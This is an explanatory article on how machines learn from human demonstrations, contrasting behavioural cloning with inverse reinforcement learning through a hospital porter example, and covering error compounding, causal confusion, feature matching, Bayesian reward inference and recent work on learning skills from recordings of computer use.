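# Learning what people are trying to achieve, and not only how they do it, by watching them perform tasks

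## What separates the means of a task from its ends?

A machine (the *learner*) can learn a task by watching a person (the *demonstrator*) perform it. Engineers train robots, driving systems and, increasingly, software assistants this way, because showing a task is often easier than describing it in full. The learner may learn the means of the task, which are the actions the demonstrator takes and what those actions bring about. Or it may learn the end, which is what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

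A hospital porter wheels trolleys from the stores to the operating theatres at night. The shorter of two corridors passes a ward, so she takes the longer one to avoid waking the patients. A machine that copies her route has learned the means, and this works as long as the ward stays where it is. If the hospital moves the ward to the longer corridor, the machine will keep to its route and wheel trolleys past the patients every night. A machine that had inferred the end, keeping the ward quiet, would switch to the shorter corridor at once, even though nobody had shown it that route.

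### The terms, and the two learning problems

Most research on the subject describes a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone making a series of choices under uncertainty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) builds the model from states, actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the porter is, what is on her trolley, and whether anyone is asleep nearby. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left at the junction. The *dynamics* are how the environment responds, written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if she takes action a in state s. Turning left almost always puts her in the left-hand corridor, while calling the lift brings it quickly on some nights and slowly on others.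 A *policy*, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The porter's policy at the junction is to take the longer corridor.

The *reward function*, r(s, a), describes the goal in numbers. It scores each step by how good that step is in itself. The porter's might include a bonus for delivering the trolley, a small penalty for each stretch of walking and a larger penalty for noise beside sleeping patients. The *discount factor*, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to present ones. With β at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A porter with a very low discount factor would mind the next few metres of walking but hardly care about the delivery at the end.

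The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the porter can expect from that state onwards. It is easy to confuse with reward. The first steps into the longer corridor earn little reward, because they add walking and deliver nothing. The porter takes them because they lead to a delivery that wakes nobody, which gives the corridor a high value.

For someone who always chooses as well as possible, Bellman's equation ties these quantities together:

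V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The best policy picks the action that maximizes this total in each state.

This calculation takes the reward function, the dynamics and the discount factor, and produces the policy. The means of a task are its policy and its dynamics, and the ends are its reward function. When the ward moves, the same action now makes noise beside sleeping patients, so the dynamics have changed but the reward function has not. A learner that has the reward function can recalculate the policy for the new building, while one that has only the old policy cannot.

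There are two learning problems. In *behavioural cloning*, the learner collects pairs of states and actions and learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, it looks for a reward function that would make the observed actions sensible. IRL needs a stronger assumption. As Rawat and Rust point out, a learner can pick up a decision rule without supposing that the person's actions are any good, but to infer preferences it must assume that the person acts to maximise some expected reward. Real people don't fit that assumption neatly, because Bellman's equation normally gives one best action in each state, and people don't always act the same way in the same state. Economists often explain this variation by supposing that the person sees things the observer does not. For example, on the one night the porter took the shorter corridor, a nurse may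 have told her that the ward was empty.

A learner can also infer a reward function without understanding the task. Suppose it explains the porter's detour by giving the shorter corridor a low score. This reward function is formally valid and predicts everything the porter did, but when the ward moves, it sends the machine the wrong way, just as the copied route did. A useful reward function would give the low score to noise near sleeping patients, wherever they are. On this point, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts cloning, which reproduces a right turn at a particular intersection, with IRL, which tries to identify the features of the expert's route that matter.

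### Ends come in layers

The porter's end is itself a means to another end. She wants the corridor quiet so that the patients sleep, and she wants them to sleep so that they recover. An *instrumental goal* is something a person wants because it leads to something else, while a *terminal goal* is something they want for its own sake. Quiet is an instrumental goal here. Recovery may be a terminal goal, or she may want it for some further reason.

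In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a 1751 book, the philosopher David Hume followed such a chain to its end. A man who is asked why he exercises says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, which for Hume marks an ultimate end. Hume argues that reasons cannot go back forever, so people must desire something for its own sake. But he also gives the same man a second set of answers, in which health is necessary for his work, work brings money, and money buys pleasure. Hume can tell the two chains apart by asking, but someone who only watched the man exercise could not. The porter's detour is ambiguous in the same way, because she may care about the patients, or she may want to avoid a complaint from the ward sister, keep her job and pay the rent. Hume's argument, if it works, establishes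 that every chain stops somewhere, but not whether two people's chains stop in the same place, or whether one person might want health both for itself and for the work.

Learners that have inferred different layers of the goal behave differently only when circumstances change. Suppose the hospital empties the ward for repainting but leaves the beds in place. A learner whose goal is a quiet ward still makes the detour, while one whose goal is sleeping patients takes the short way. Or suppose a patient's heart stops in theatre and the trolley carries the defibrillator. A learner that has inferred only that patients should sleep takes the longer corridor, while one that has inferred that they should recover runs past the ward, even though this wakes the patients there.

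What counts as the end of a task depends on where somebody, usually the designer of the learner, has drawn the task's boundary, because the mathematics doesn't determine which layer is the right one. If the state covers only corridors and noise, the reward function has to reward quiet, because there is nothing else to reward. If the state also includes the patients' health, the function can reward recovery instead. Quiet then has no reward of its own and matters only through its value, because quiet nights tend to lead to recovery. An instrumental goal is, roughly, a state with high value and little reward of its own.

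### One task, or everything a person values

If we keep asking why the porter does what she does, the answers eventually go beyond the hospital to what she wants from her life, and for the world after it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, distinguish between learning these distant goals and learning more immediate ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the two in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *ambitious* value learning, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. In *narrow* value learning, it learns the subgoals and instrumental values that the person is pursuing now. Christiano's examples of narrow goals are getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing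 anybody and fixing one bug without introducing others, and the porter's goal of keeping the ward quiet on the way to theatre is of the same kind.

The ambitious version is more appealing in theory but far harder. It has to settle matters on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubts that there is always one unified thing a person wants. The system would also have to extend those preferences to questions nobody has faced yet, about unforeseen technologies or which kinds of creature deserve concern. He thinks it is unclear how anyone would do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looks tractable. Where preferences are muddled, it need only do as well as a person would, with improvements that people would reliably recognise as such.

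The narrow version may not solve the problem that matters. A sufficiently capable machine will make much better long-term plans than people can and carry out tasks in ways no person would think of, so knowing about a user's appointment on Tuesday will give it little guidance. Christiano replies that some instrumental goals would still be useful guides. People want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they use, to acquire resources, and to understand better what they themselves want. A machine that learned those goals robustly could use all its abilities to pursue them and leave the deeper questions to its users. It could also correct the mistakes people make while they deliberate, without knowing what they will conclude. This seems a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the machine learning a concept like "effective control" correctly, and Christiano himself says that the relationship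 between narrow learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood.

Some later writers use "narrow" more loosely, for any method that produces wanted behaviour within a limited domain, including plain copying. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a machine that copied a complicated job well enough would probably have to learn some of the worker's subgoals.

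### What a learner gains from knowing the end

The first gain, as in the porter's story, is the ability to cope with a changed situation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics of its training, with a reward function, which can in principle transfer to new ones. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses for comparison a cloned policy that repeats the expert's action wherever the expert has been and chooses at random everywhere else. In a new environment, this policy can behave meaninglessly and may break any constraints that apply there. The random choice is a modelling convention. A real neural network would behave in a more orderly way in an unfamiliar corridor, but the demonstrations alone do not determine what it would do.

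Economists face the same difficulty in public policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so economists can't tell from past purchases alone what Danes would do under a much lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Researchers have also used the method on Google Maps data from 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

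A machine that infers the goal of a task can also do better than the person it watched. Pure imitation aims only to match the demonstrator, but a machine that has inferred why the porter goes the long way round can look for options she never tried, such as softer wheels or a delivery when the ward is awake. It can avoid her errors too. If she is tired one night in twenty and forgets the detour, a machine that copies her faithfully will also wake the patients one night in twenty. One that infers her goal can treat those nights as lapses, provided it can tell a lapse from a change of mind.

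Despite these advantages, a machine that learns a slightly wrong goal will search for the best way to satisfy it and may act very differently from the porter, whereas one that learns a slightly wrong route still does something close to what she did. That is why safety researchers don't all favor learning ends over means.

### Where the problem comes from

In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse of the usual reinforcement learning problem, which is to find good behaviour for a given reward function. He asked how to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Two years later he and Andrew Ng worked out the mathematics in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. They also found that many reward functions can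 make the same policy optimal, a difficulty the field still faces. Economists had independently arrived at much the same problem, and in 1987 John Rust published a method for inferring preferences from sequences of choices.

By the mid-2010s, research agendas on AI safety had taken up the question. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that it is hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could become confident that a machine has learned people's true goals rather than similar ones that diverge in some case nobody has found yet. They also objected that IRL assumes its demonstrators are optimising a reward function, when people are often irrational, ill-informed and incompetent. One alternative they considered was to go back to the means and have the machine do what a trusted human would have done given time to think. But they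 worried that a machine might operate on that person's brain to find out what the person would have done, and that imitating an engineer at work on a new jet engine might require a psychological model that is harder to build than a machine that does the engineering.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of open problems that Richard Mallah wrote for a conference, describes the choice as a trade-off between the depth of the objective that researchers would like to uncover and the ease with which a machine can learn shorter-term or instrumental goals. Mallah treats narrow values as a sensible next step and says researchers still need to learn how to tell instrumental values from fundamental ones. The porter example suggests why deeper objectives are harder to learn. An observer can learn about her route on every shift, but about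 quiet only when the ward moves or empties, and about recovery perhaps only on the one night in a year when speed and quiet conflict.

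## What can a machine learn by copying actions alone?

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to take over the porter's night round, and its engineers choose behavioural cloning. They record her for several weeks and fit a predictor, usually a neural network, to the pairs of states and actions. This means finding the policy π that gives the highest probability to what she actually did, by maximising

Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

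where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. If she took the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20, the best-fitting policy gives that turn a probability of 0.95. Finally, the engineers put the policy in charge. The robot observes its situation, draws an action from the policy, observes the new situation and repeats. Nothing in the procedure tells it what the trip is for.

The method is simple and often works. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list self-driving cars, navigation and game playing among the uses of learning from demonstrations, and they treat generating text one word at a time as the same kind of problem. The difficulty is that the engineers fit the predictor to situations the porter got herself into, but once the robot is moving, its own actions determine which situations it meets.

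### Why small errors can grow

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier. The bound applies to a task of T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. If the copied policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, its expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

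The square comes from adding up the consequences of a first mistake. Until the robot makes one, it meets the same situations as the porter, so the chance that its first mistake falls on any particular step is at most about ε. After that it may be in the laundry, where she never went and the recordings give no guidance. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

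ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a trip of 30 steps loses about half a step on average, and a trip of 60 steps loses nearly two. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the damage. Some problems really are this bad, but many are more forgiving, because a robot that drifts towards a wall can steer back if the porter sometimes drifted too and the recordings show how she corrected it.

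Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The engineers train a first policy on the porter's recordings and let the robot run it. They then show her the situations the robot got into and ask what she would have done in each. They add her answers to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. If the robot keeps ending up in the laundry, the data soon include what she would do to get out.

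After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the porter needs two steps to correct a wrong turn, u is 2 and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the trip. If the robot can tip the trolley down a staircase, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But it needs a demonstrator who is available to answer questions, and many projects have only recordings.

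### What later theory changed

For more than a decade, researchers widely took the quadratic bound to mean that copying from recordings alone is fundamentally worse than copying with a demonstrator available to consult. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap is smaller than researchers had thought. The older argument starts from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues studied how many demonstrations a learner needs and analysed whole runs of the task instead of single steps.

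If a candidate policy would disagree with the porter somewhere on one trip in ten, the chance that fifty recorded trips contain no such disagreement is about one in two hundred, so the engineers can almost certainly rule it out. The number of trips they need depends on how many candidates they have to rule out, not on how long each trip is. With |Π| candidate policies and n demonstrations, the share of runs with any mistake falls roughly as log|Π|/n. The loss on a failed run is at most T, so the expected loss is about T log|Π|/n, whereas the standard analysis gave T² log|Π|/n.

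This holds when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy applies one rule throughout the task, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's true policy. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, even being able to consult the demonstrator on demand brings no general improvement. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, quadratic growth can return. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert did not widen as the task got longer. They still think the instabilities that engineers report are probably real, and that the assumptions used in current theory are too coarse to explain them.

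Their guarantee holds even if the demonstrator is bad at the task, and the learner isn't given the reward function. A robot that does almost exactly what the porter does will get almost the same reward as she does, whether the reward measures quiet, recovery or the ward sister's approval. The robot can therefore serve a goal without having learned it, but only as long as the building stays the same.

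### Copying a by-product of the action

Even in an unchanged building, a machine can learn to predict the porter's actions well from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained to copy a driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although braking is what turns on the light.

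Such a bad rule can score well because braking lasts for many frames. If the driver brakes for 50 video frames at a time, the light is off in the first frame and on in the other 49, so the rule is right in 49 of the 50. It is wrong in the frame where braking has to begin, so a car that follows the rule never brakes. The porter's robot could fail in the same way if a motion sensor lights the longer corridor as she enters. The robot would learn to keep going when the corridor is lit, so it would wait at the junction while the corridor stayed dark.

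De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration, and ran their experiments on five standard control tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They made two versions of each task, one of which also showed the learner the demonstrator's previous action, in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Both sets of policies predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

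They found the same pattern in an earlier driving study by other researchers, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but when driving, it covered 145 units of distance against 269 and had about twice as many collisions. This is weaker evidence than the five controlled tasks because the collision figures varied a lot between runs and the study wasn't designed to test for causal confusion.

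The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only a few frames, but those frames occur on nearly every trip. By Foster and colleagues' reasoning, enough recorded trips should expose the error, which fits the finding that some of the confused policies caught up when trained on more data. But more data may not always help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a shortcut in robot control that solves the imitation problem exactly, so no number of demonstrations would remove it.

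De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then find which subset worked. They did this either by asking the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or by letting the robot try the task and adding up its reward. Trying the task usually worked within tens of attempts. Asking the expert helped in the two simpler control tasks but not in the Atari games, and the researchers suspect that agreement with an expert is an imperfect measure of performance. The better remedy therefore relied on a score for the outcome, which gave information about the goal that the copied actions had not.

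*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) pointed out that these tests used fairly simple environments with a planted clue. It deals with the most common natural case, in which a policy that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action. The 2026 robotics paper lists other cases, including driving policies that see their own speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general-purpose robot policies that base their actions on the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Some researchers attribute these failures to feedback between a policy and its own inputs instead of confusion about causes. Whichever explanation is right, the 2026 paper finds that each case has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

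### Learning from video what actions do

Cloning needs a record of the actions, and most video has none. A video of someone using a spreadsheet shows a menu opening, but it doesn't record the click that opened it. Engineers estimate the missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, p(a | s, s′), which predicts each action from the frames before and after it. They train the model on a small set of recordings with known actions, use it to label a much larger collection of ordinary video, and then clone the labelled behaviour. Using these labels, a learner can also fit the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a).

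Guessing a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. A model can work out that the porter has just turned left from only two frames and an understanding of how trolleys move, but to predict the turn it needs some idea of where she is going. That is why a small labelled set is enough, and also why the method by itself reveals so little about people's purposes. It can also miss parts of how they do a task that film doesn't show, such as the porter listening for voices from the ward when she pauses.

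OpenAI used this approach in its 2022 Video PreTraining project. Contractors played the game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. A model trained on these recordings then labelled the actions in about 70,000 hours of internet video. VideoAgentTrek, a system from 2025, applies the idea to office software. It finds the moments in tutorial videos when somebody clicks or types, works out the details of each action, and uses the results to train agents that operate computers.

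Even when a recording includes the clicks, a model still has to work out what they accomplished. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model each recorded event along with the screenshots before and after it. The model describes a click at a pair of screen coordinates as "bring the Codex app to the foreground". This description names the click's effect, so it can be matched to the same effect on a different screen.

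### Recordings of work in 2026

Some recent systems for office work turn recordings into written instructions instead of fitting a predictor to actions. A language model writes the instructions, often called a *skill*, and an agent reads them when it does the job. *Work2Skill* (October 2026), for example, recorded 350 demonstrations of computer tasks, about eight and a half hours in all, and matched the video to the keystrokes, clicks and button names. An AI agent goes through each recording, returns to unclear moments and writes the skill. It leaves out details specific to that occasion and keeps the rules, which steps depend on others, and the checks that show the job is done.

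The developers tested four AI models with and without the skills. The skills raised average scores by 4.7 to 10.5 points out of 100 on MyPCBench, a benchmark of personal office tasks, and by 3.1 to 7.5 points on part of OSWorld-Verified, a broader benchmark. GPT-5.5 completed 48% of MyPCBench tasks in full with the skills, up from 23% without them. These were the tasks that people had demonstrated. When the developers changed the details, such as the destination, date and seat on a flight booking, the same skills still raised scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points.

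One task, booking a restaurant for ten people, shows how the completion checks help. The agent had to look into three fallback restaurants and save two favourites before confirming. With guidance that two rival methods had extracted from the same demonstration, it made the main booking but left much of the rest undone, and scored 55 out of 100. With Work2Skill's guidance, which was to recheck fields that reset when it moved between pages and to confirm only at the end, it scored 100. However, Work2Skill does not infer what the task is for. The demonstrators worked from a written instruction, the agent that writes the skill reads the same instruction, and the agent that uses the skill gets a new one.

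Jiang and colleagues' method, Task Model Induction, works without that help. It takes an unlabeled recording of a whole working session, sorts the activity into separate tasks, and builds two descriptions of each. One is a tree of objectives, from the whole task down to single activities. The other is a procedure made of sequences and loops, where a loop can include a completion check, such as "revise and rebuild the website until it passes". To test the sorting, they cut up recordings of up to 15 tasks and shuffled the pieces. The method regrouped them with an agreement score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect. On 38 recorded sessions of human work, an AI judge found that the tasks the method identified matched the ones people had been given in 95% of cases. A second judge put the figure at 89%.

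The procedures are less reliable. The first judge found accurate descriptions for 75% of the steps, compared with 30% for a simpler summary. The second judge's figures were 88% and 69%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. Another agent solved 18.6% of new tasks using skills built from these descriptions, 14.3% using skills from the best alternative source, and 8.6% with no skill.

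Of the systems here, this one comes closest to recording people's goals, but its objectives are subgoals of the task, such as "provision reviewer accounts", and go no further than what the session was meant to produce. Jiang and colleagues also left branching out of the procedures, because a recording shows the path a person took and usually not the alternatives they rejected. The porter's detour has the same problem. Film of her walking down the longer corridor doesn't show that she decided against the shorter one.

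Commercial products work similarly. OpenAI has a feature called Record & Replay, and Anthropic released a similar feature for its assistant Claude in July 2026. *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) suggests using Claude's version for jobs such as filing invoices or preparing a weekly sales report. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, a user can record about ten minutes of screen activity, clicks, typing and speech. Claude then proposes a skill for the user to read and accept or reject. The recording supplies the steps and any checks the user makes on screen. The reasons come mainly from the user's narration, which Anthropic recommends because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step.

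Meta had a more modest aim, which was to teach its models the basic movements of computer use. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in April that the company was installing software on US employees' work computers to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots. Meta said its models needed real examples of people doing things such as navigating dropdown menus. Such data records the steps people take, but does not state their purposes or mark when a task is complete. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company paused the programme in June after leaving sensitive data exposed. More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan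 backfired* (2026). By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had used the data to train any model.

Hadid and Khandekar (2026), in *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, reported in October that factory workers in India were being asked to wear GoPro cameras so that robots could eventually take over their jobs. The cameras can capture the workers' movements and their effects on the object, including what a finished piece looks like. The footage doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need, so engineers have to infer them, and it doesn't show why a worker sets a piece aside.

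### When copying is enough

Copying actions is enough when the task stays the same as in the recordings and the demonstrator already does it as well as anyone needs. It also helps if mistakes are easy to correct, or if the recordings show people recovering from them. Filing the same kind of invoice in the same program every week fits this description well. A robot on the porter's round fits it only while the ward stays in the same place.

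A good enough copier might cope with the move, because predicting the porter in every circumstance may require knowing what she wants. De Haan and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that a policy can stay accurate under arbitrary changes to its inputs only if it has identified the true causes of the demonstrator's actions. If sleeping patients cause the detour, a copier that predicts her correctly wherever the ward is must respond to sleeping patients.

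But a copier can respond to the right causes without having the porter's goal. It might contain only the rule "avoid whichever corridor has people asleep beside it". That rule works perfectly in the new building, but unlike a reward function, it can't rank options the porter never used, such as softer wheels. In a small enough hospital, the copier could even be a table listing her action in every possible situation, with no representation of a goal. Tables become impractical as situations multiply, and a network trained on thousands of people with different aims might well predict their actions more efficiently by keeping track of what each is trying to do. The language model in Jiang and colleagues' system can name the task behind most recordings, so models trained largely by prediction can evidently represent other people's goals. Accuracy on more recordings of the same kind won't show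 whether a particular copier represents those goals and acts on them, since the confused policies in Pong passed that test too. The engineers would have to move the ward and see which corridor the robot takes.

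## How is a goal inferred from behaviour?

Planning computes a policy from a reward function and the dynamics. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with the porter's actions and infers the reward functions that would have made them sensible.

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy, but both need the environment's dynamics as an input. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats Stuart Russell's original list of what a learner needs: measurements of the demonstrator's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of her sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Without the model, a learner can't tell what purpose an action served. Suppose the longer corridor takes five minutes and the shorter one three. A learner that wrongly believes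 the shorter corridor takes seven will conclude that the demonstrator took the longer one because she was in a hurry, and a learner that doesn't know about the ward will see no reason for the detour.

### Conditions on the reward

Ng and Russell gave the first mathematical answer in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In its simplest form, the demonstrator always chooses optimally, the learner knows her whole policy, and each state has its own reward. Put the rewards in a list R, and let the matrix P_π hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under her policy. Bellman's equation then gives the value of every state at once:

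V = (I − βP_π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. Her policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action a would lead on average to states of higher value. That means P_π V must be at least as large as P_a V, or

(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

The learner can calculate everything to the left of R from the dynamics and the policy. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the conditions linear in the unknown rewards. Each condition rules out part of the space of possible reward functions, but a whole region usually remains.

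The porter's case has only one condition. If each minute of walking carries a penalty of t and passing the ward carries a penalty of w, the long route is worth −5t and the short one −3t − w (leaving out discounting). The long route is optimal if w is at least 2t. Her detour therefore shows that passing the ward bothers her at least as much as two minutes of walking, but it could bother her as much as two hundred. The condition also holds if both penalties are zero, because a porter who cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer either corridor.

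To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell had to add rules, which course slides from Brown University (2024) describe. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a cap on the rewards so that the margin can't grow without limit. It can also subtract a penalty for large rewards, which leaves most states with no reward. These rules are convenient, but they have little to do with the porter. In her case, the margin is widest when the ward is as unpleasant as the cap allows and walking is as pleasant as it allows, so the learner would conclude that she enjoys a long walk. The slides call the original algorithm impractical but an important first step.

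### Matching what the behaviour adds up to

A machine can do as well as the demonstrator without settling which reward function is hers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ lists the features and w their unknown weights. For the porter, the features might be minutes of walking and passes of the ward. Each policy π produces a certain discounted total of each feature on average, which they call its *feature expectations*:

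μ(π) = E[ Σ βᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. If the expectations differ by at most ε, the values also differ by at most ε, provided the weights have a total size of at most 1.

If the porter takes the longer corridor on 19 nights out of 20, on average she walks for 4.9 minutes and passes the ward 0.05 times per trip. A robot with the same averages does equally well by her standards, whether she minds walking, passing the ward, or neither.

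To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε. The designers can then pick a policy from the collection, or have the machine pick one at random before each trip, with the odds set so that the averages match. The guaranteed limit on the number of rounds depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so the method can be used in large environments.

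Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm in a motorway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a polite one and one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The weights it inferred mostly made sense too. Collisions got −0.08 in the polite style and +0.23 in the destructive one. But in a third style, where the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight, although the driver was indifferent to them. Abbeel and Ng's theory covers only how well the policy performs, and they say the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

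The method also works only if someone has listed the right features. If the list includes time and distance but not the ward, no choice of weights can express what the porter is doing. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is very hard to write as a function of lanes and distances.

### Weighing goals by probability

Ng and Russell's conditions have no room for mistakes. If the porter takes both corridors in what looks like the same situation, both must be optimal, so the ward must cost her exactly as much as two minutes of walking. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this by assuming that she usually chooses well but not always. An assumption of this kind, about how a person's goals lead to the person's actions, is called a *behavioural model*. Theirs is the one most researchers still use:

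P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward the porter can expect if she takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. α measures the learner's confidence in the porter's ability to choose well. Someone who behaves this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. She chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so she takes better options more often.

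We can now compare two goals, with α set to 1 and a penalty of 1 for each minute of walking. Under goal A, the porter cares only about speed, while under goal B she also counts a penalty of 4 for passing the ward.

| Goal | Long route | Short route | Probability of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed only | −5 | −3 | e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) = 0.12 |
| B: speed and a quiet ward | −5 | −7 | e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 0.88 |

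Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities of the goals:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

If the learner starts with equal probabilities for A and B and sees the porter take the long route once, the probability of B becomes 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. Each further detour multiplies the odds of B by e², about 7.4. After three detours in total, the odds are about 403 to 1 and the probability of B is about 0.998. If the porter took the shorter corridor one night, the odds would be divided by 7.4, so a lapse lowers the probability of B without ruling it out.

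The answer depends on the learner's starting assumptions. If one assumption were that only one porter in a hundred cares about noise, the same three detours would raise the probability of B to about 0.80. With α at 0.5, a single detour would raise it from 0.5 to only 0.73, because a careless porter might well have gone the long way by accident. The multiplication also treats each night as an independent choice. If the floor of the shorter corridor was wet all week, the three detours are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The learner can also weigh only the goals it has been given. A third goal that predicted the same detours, such as avoiding the ward sister, would gain probability in the same proportion as B however long the learner watched.

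Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when a machine is unsure of the reward, no policy does better in expectation than the one that is best for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Before the first night, the average penalty for passing the ward is 2, so the two corridors are equally good. After one detour, the average is about 3.5, so the robot should go the long way.

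This calculation is easy with two goals, but with a separate reward for every state there are infinitely many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends more time where the probability is high. The program must find the best policy for the current candidate at each step, so it solves the planning problem thousands of times. They reduce the computation by starting from the previous step's policy, which usually needs few changes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces it further by walking through possible values instead, because calculating rewards from values takes much less work than the reverse.

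Their tests used random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed demonstrator, one that had stopped learning slightly too early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and the best policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators really did have reward functions, so candidate reward functions were at least the right kind of explanation for their behaviour.

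### Maximum entropy

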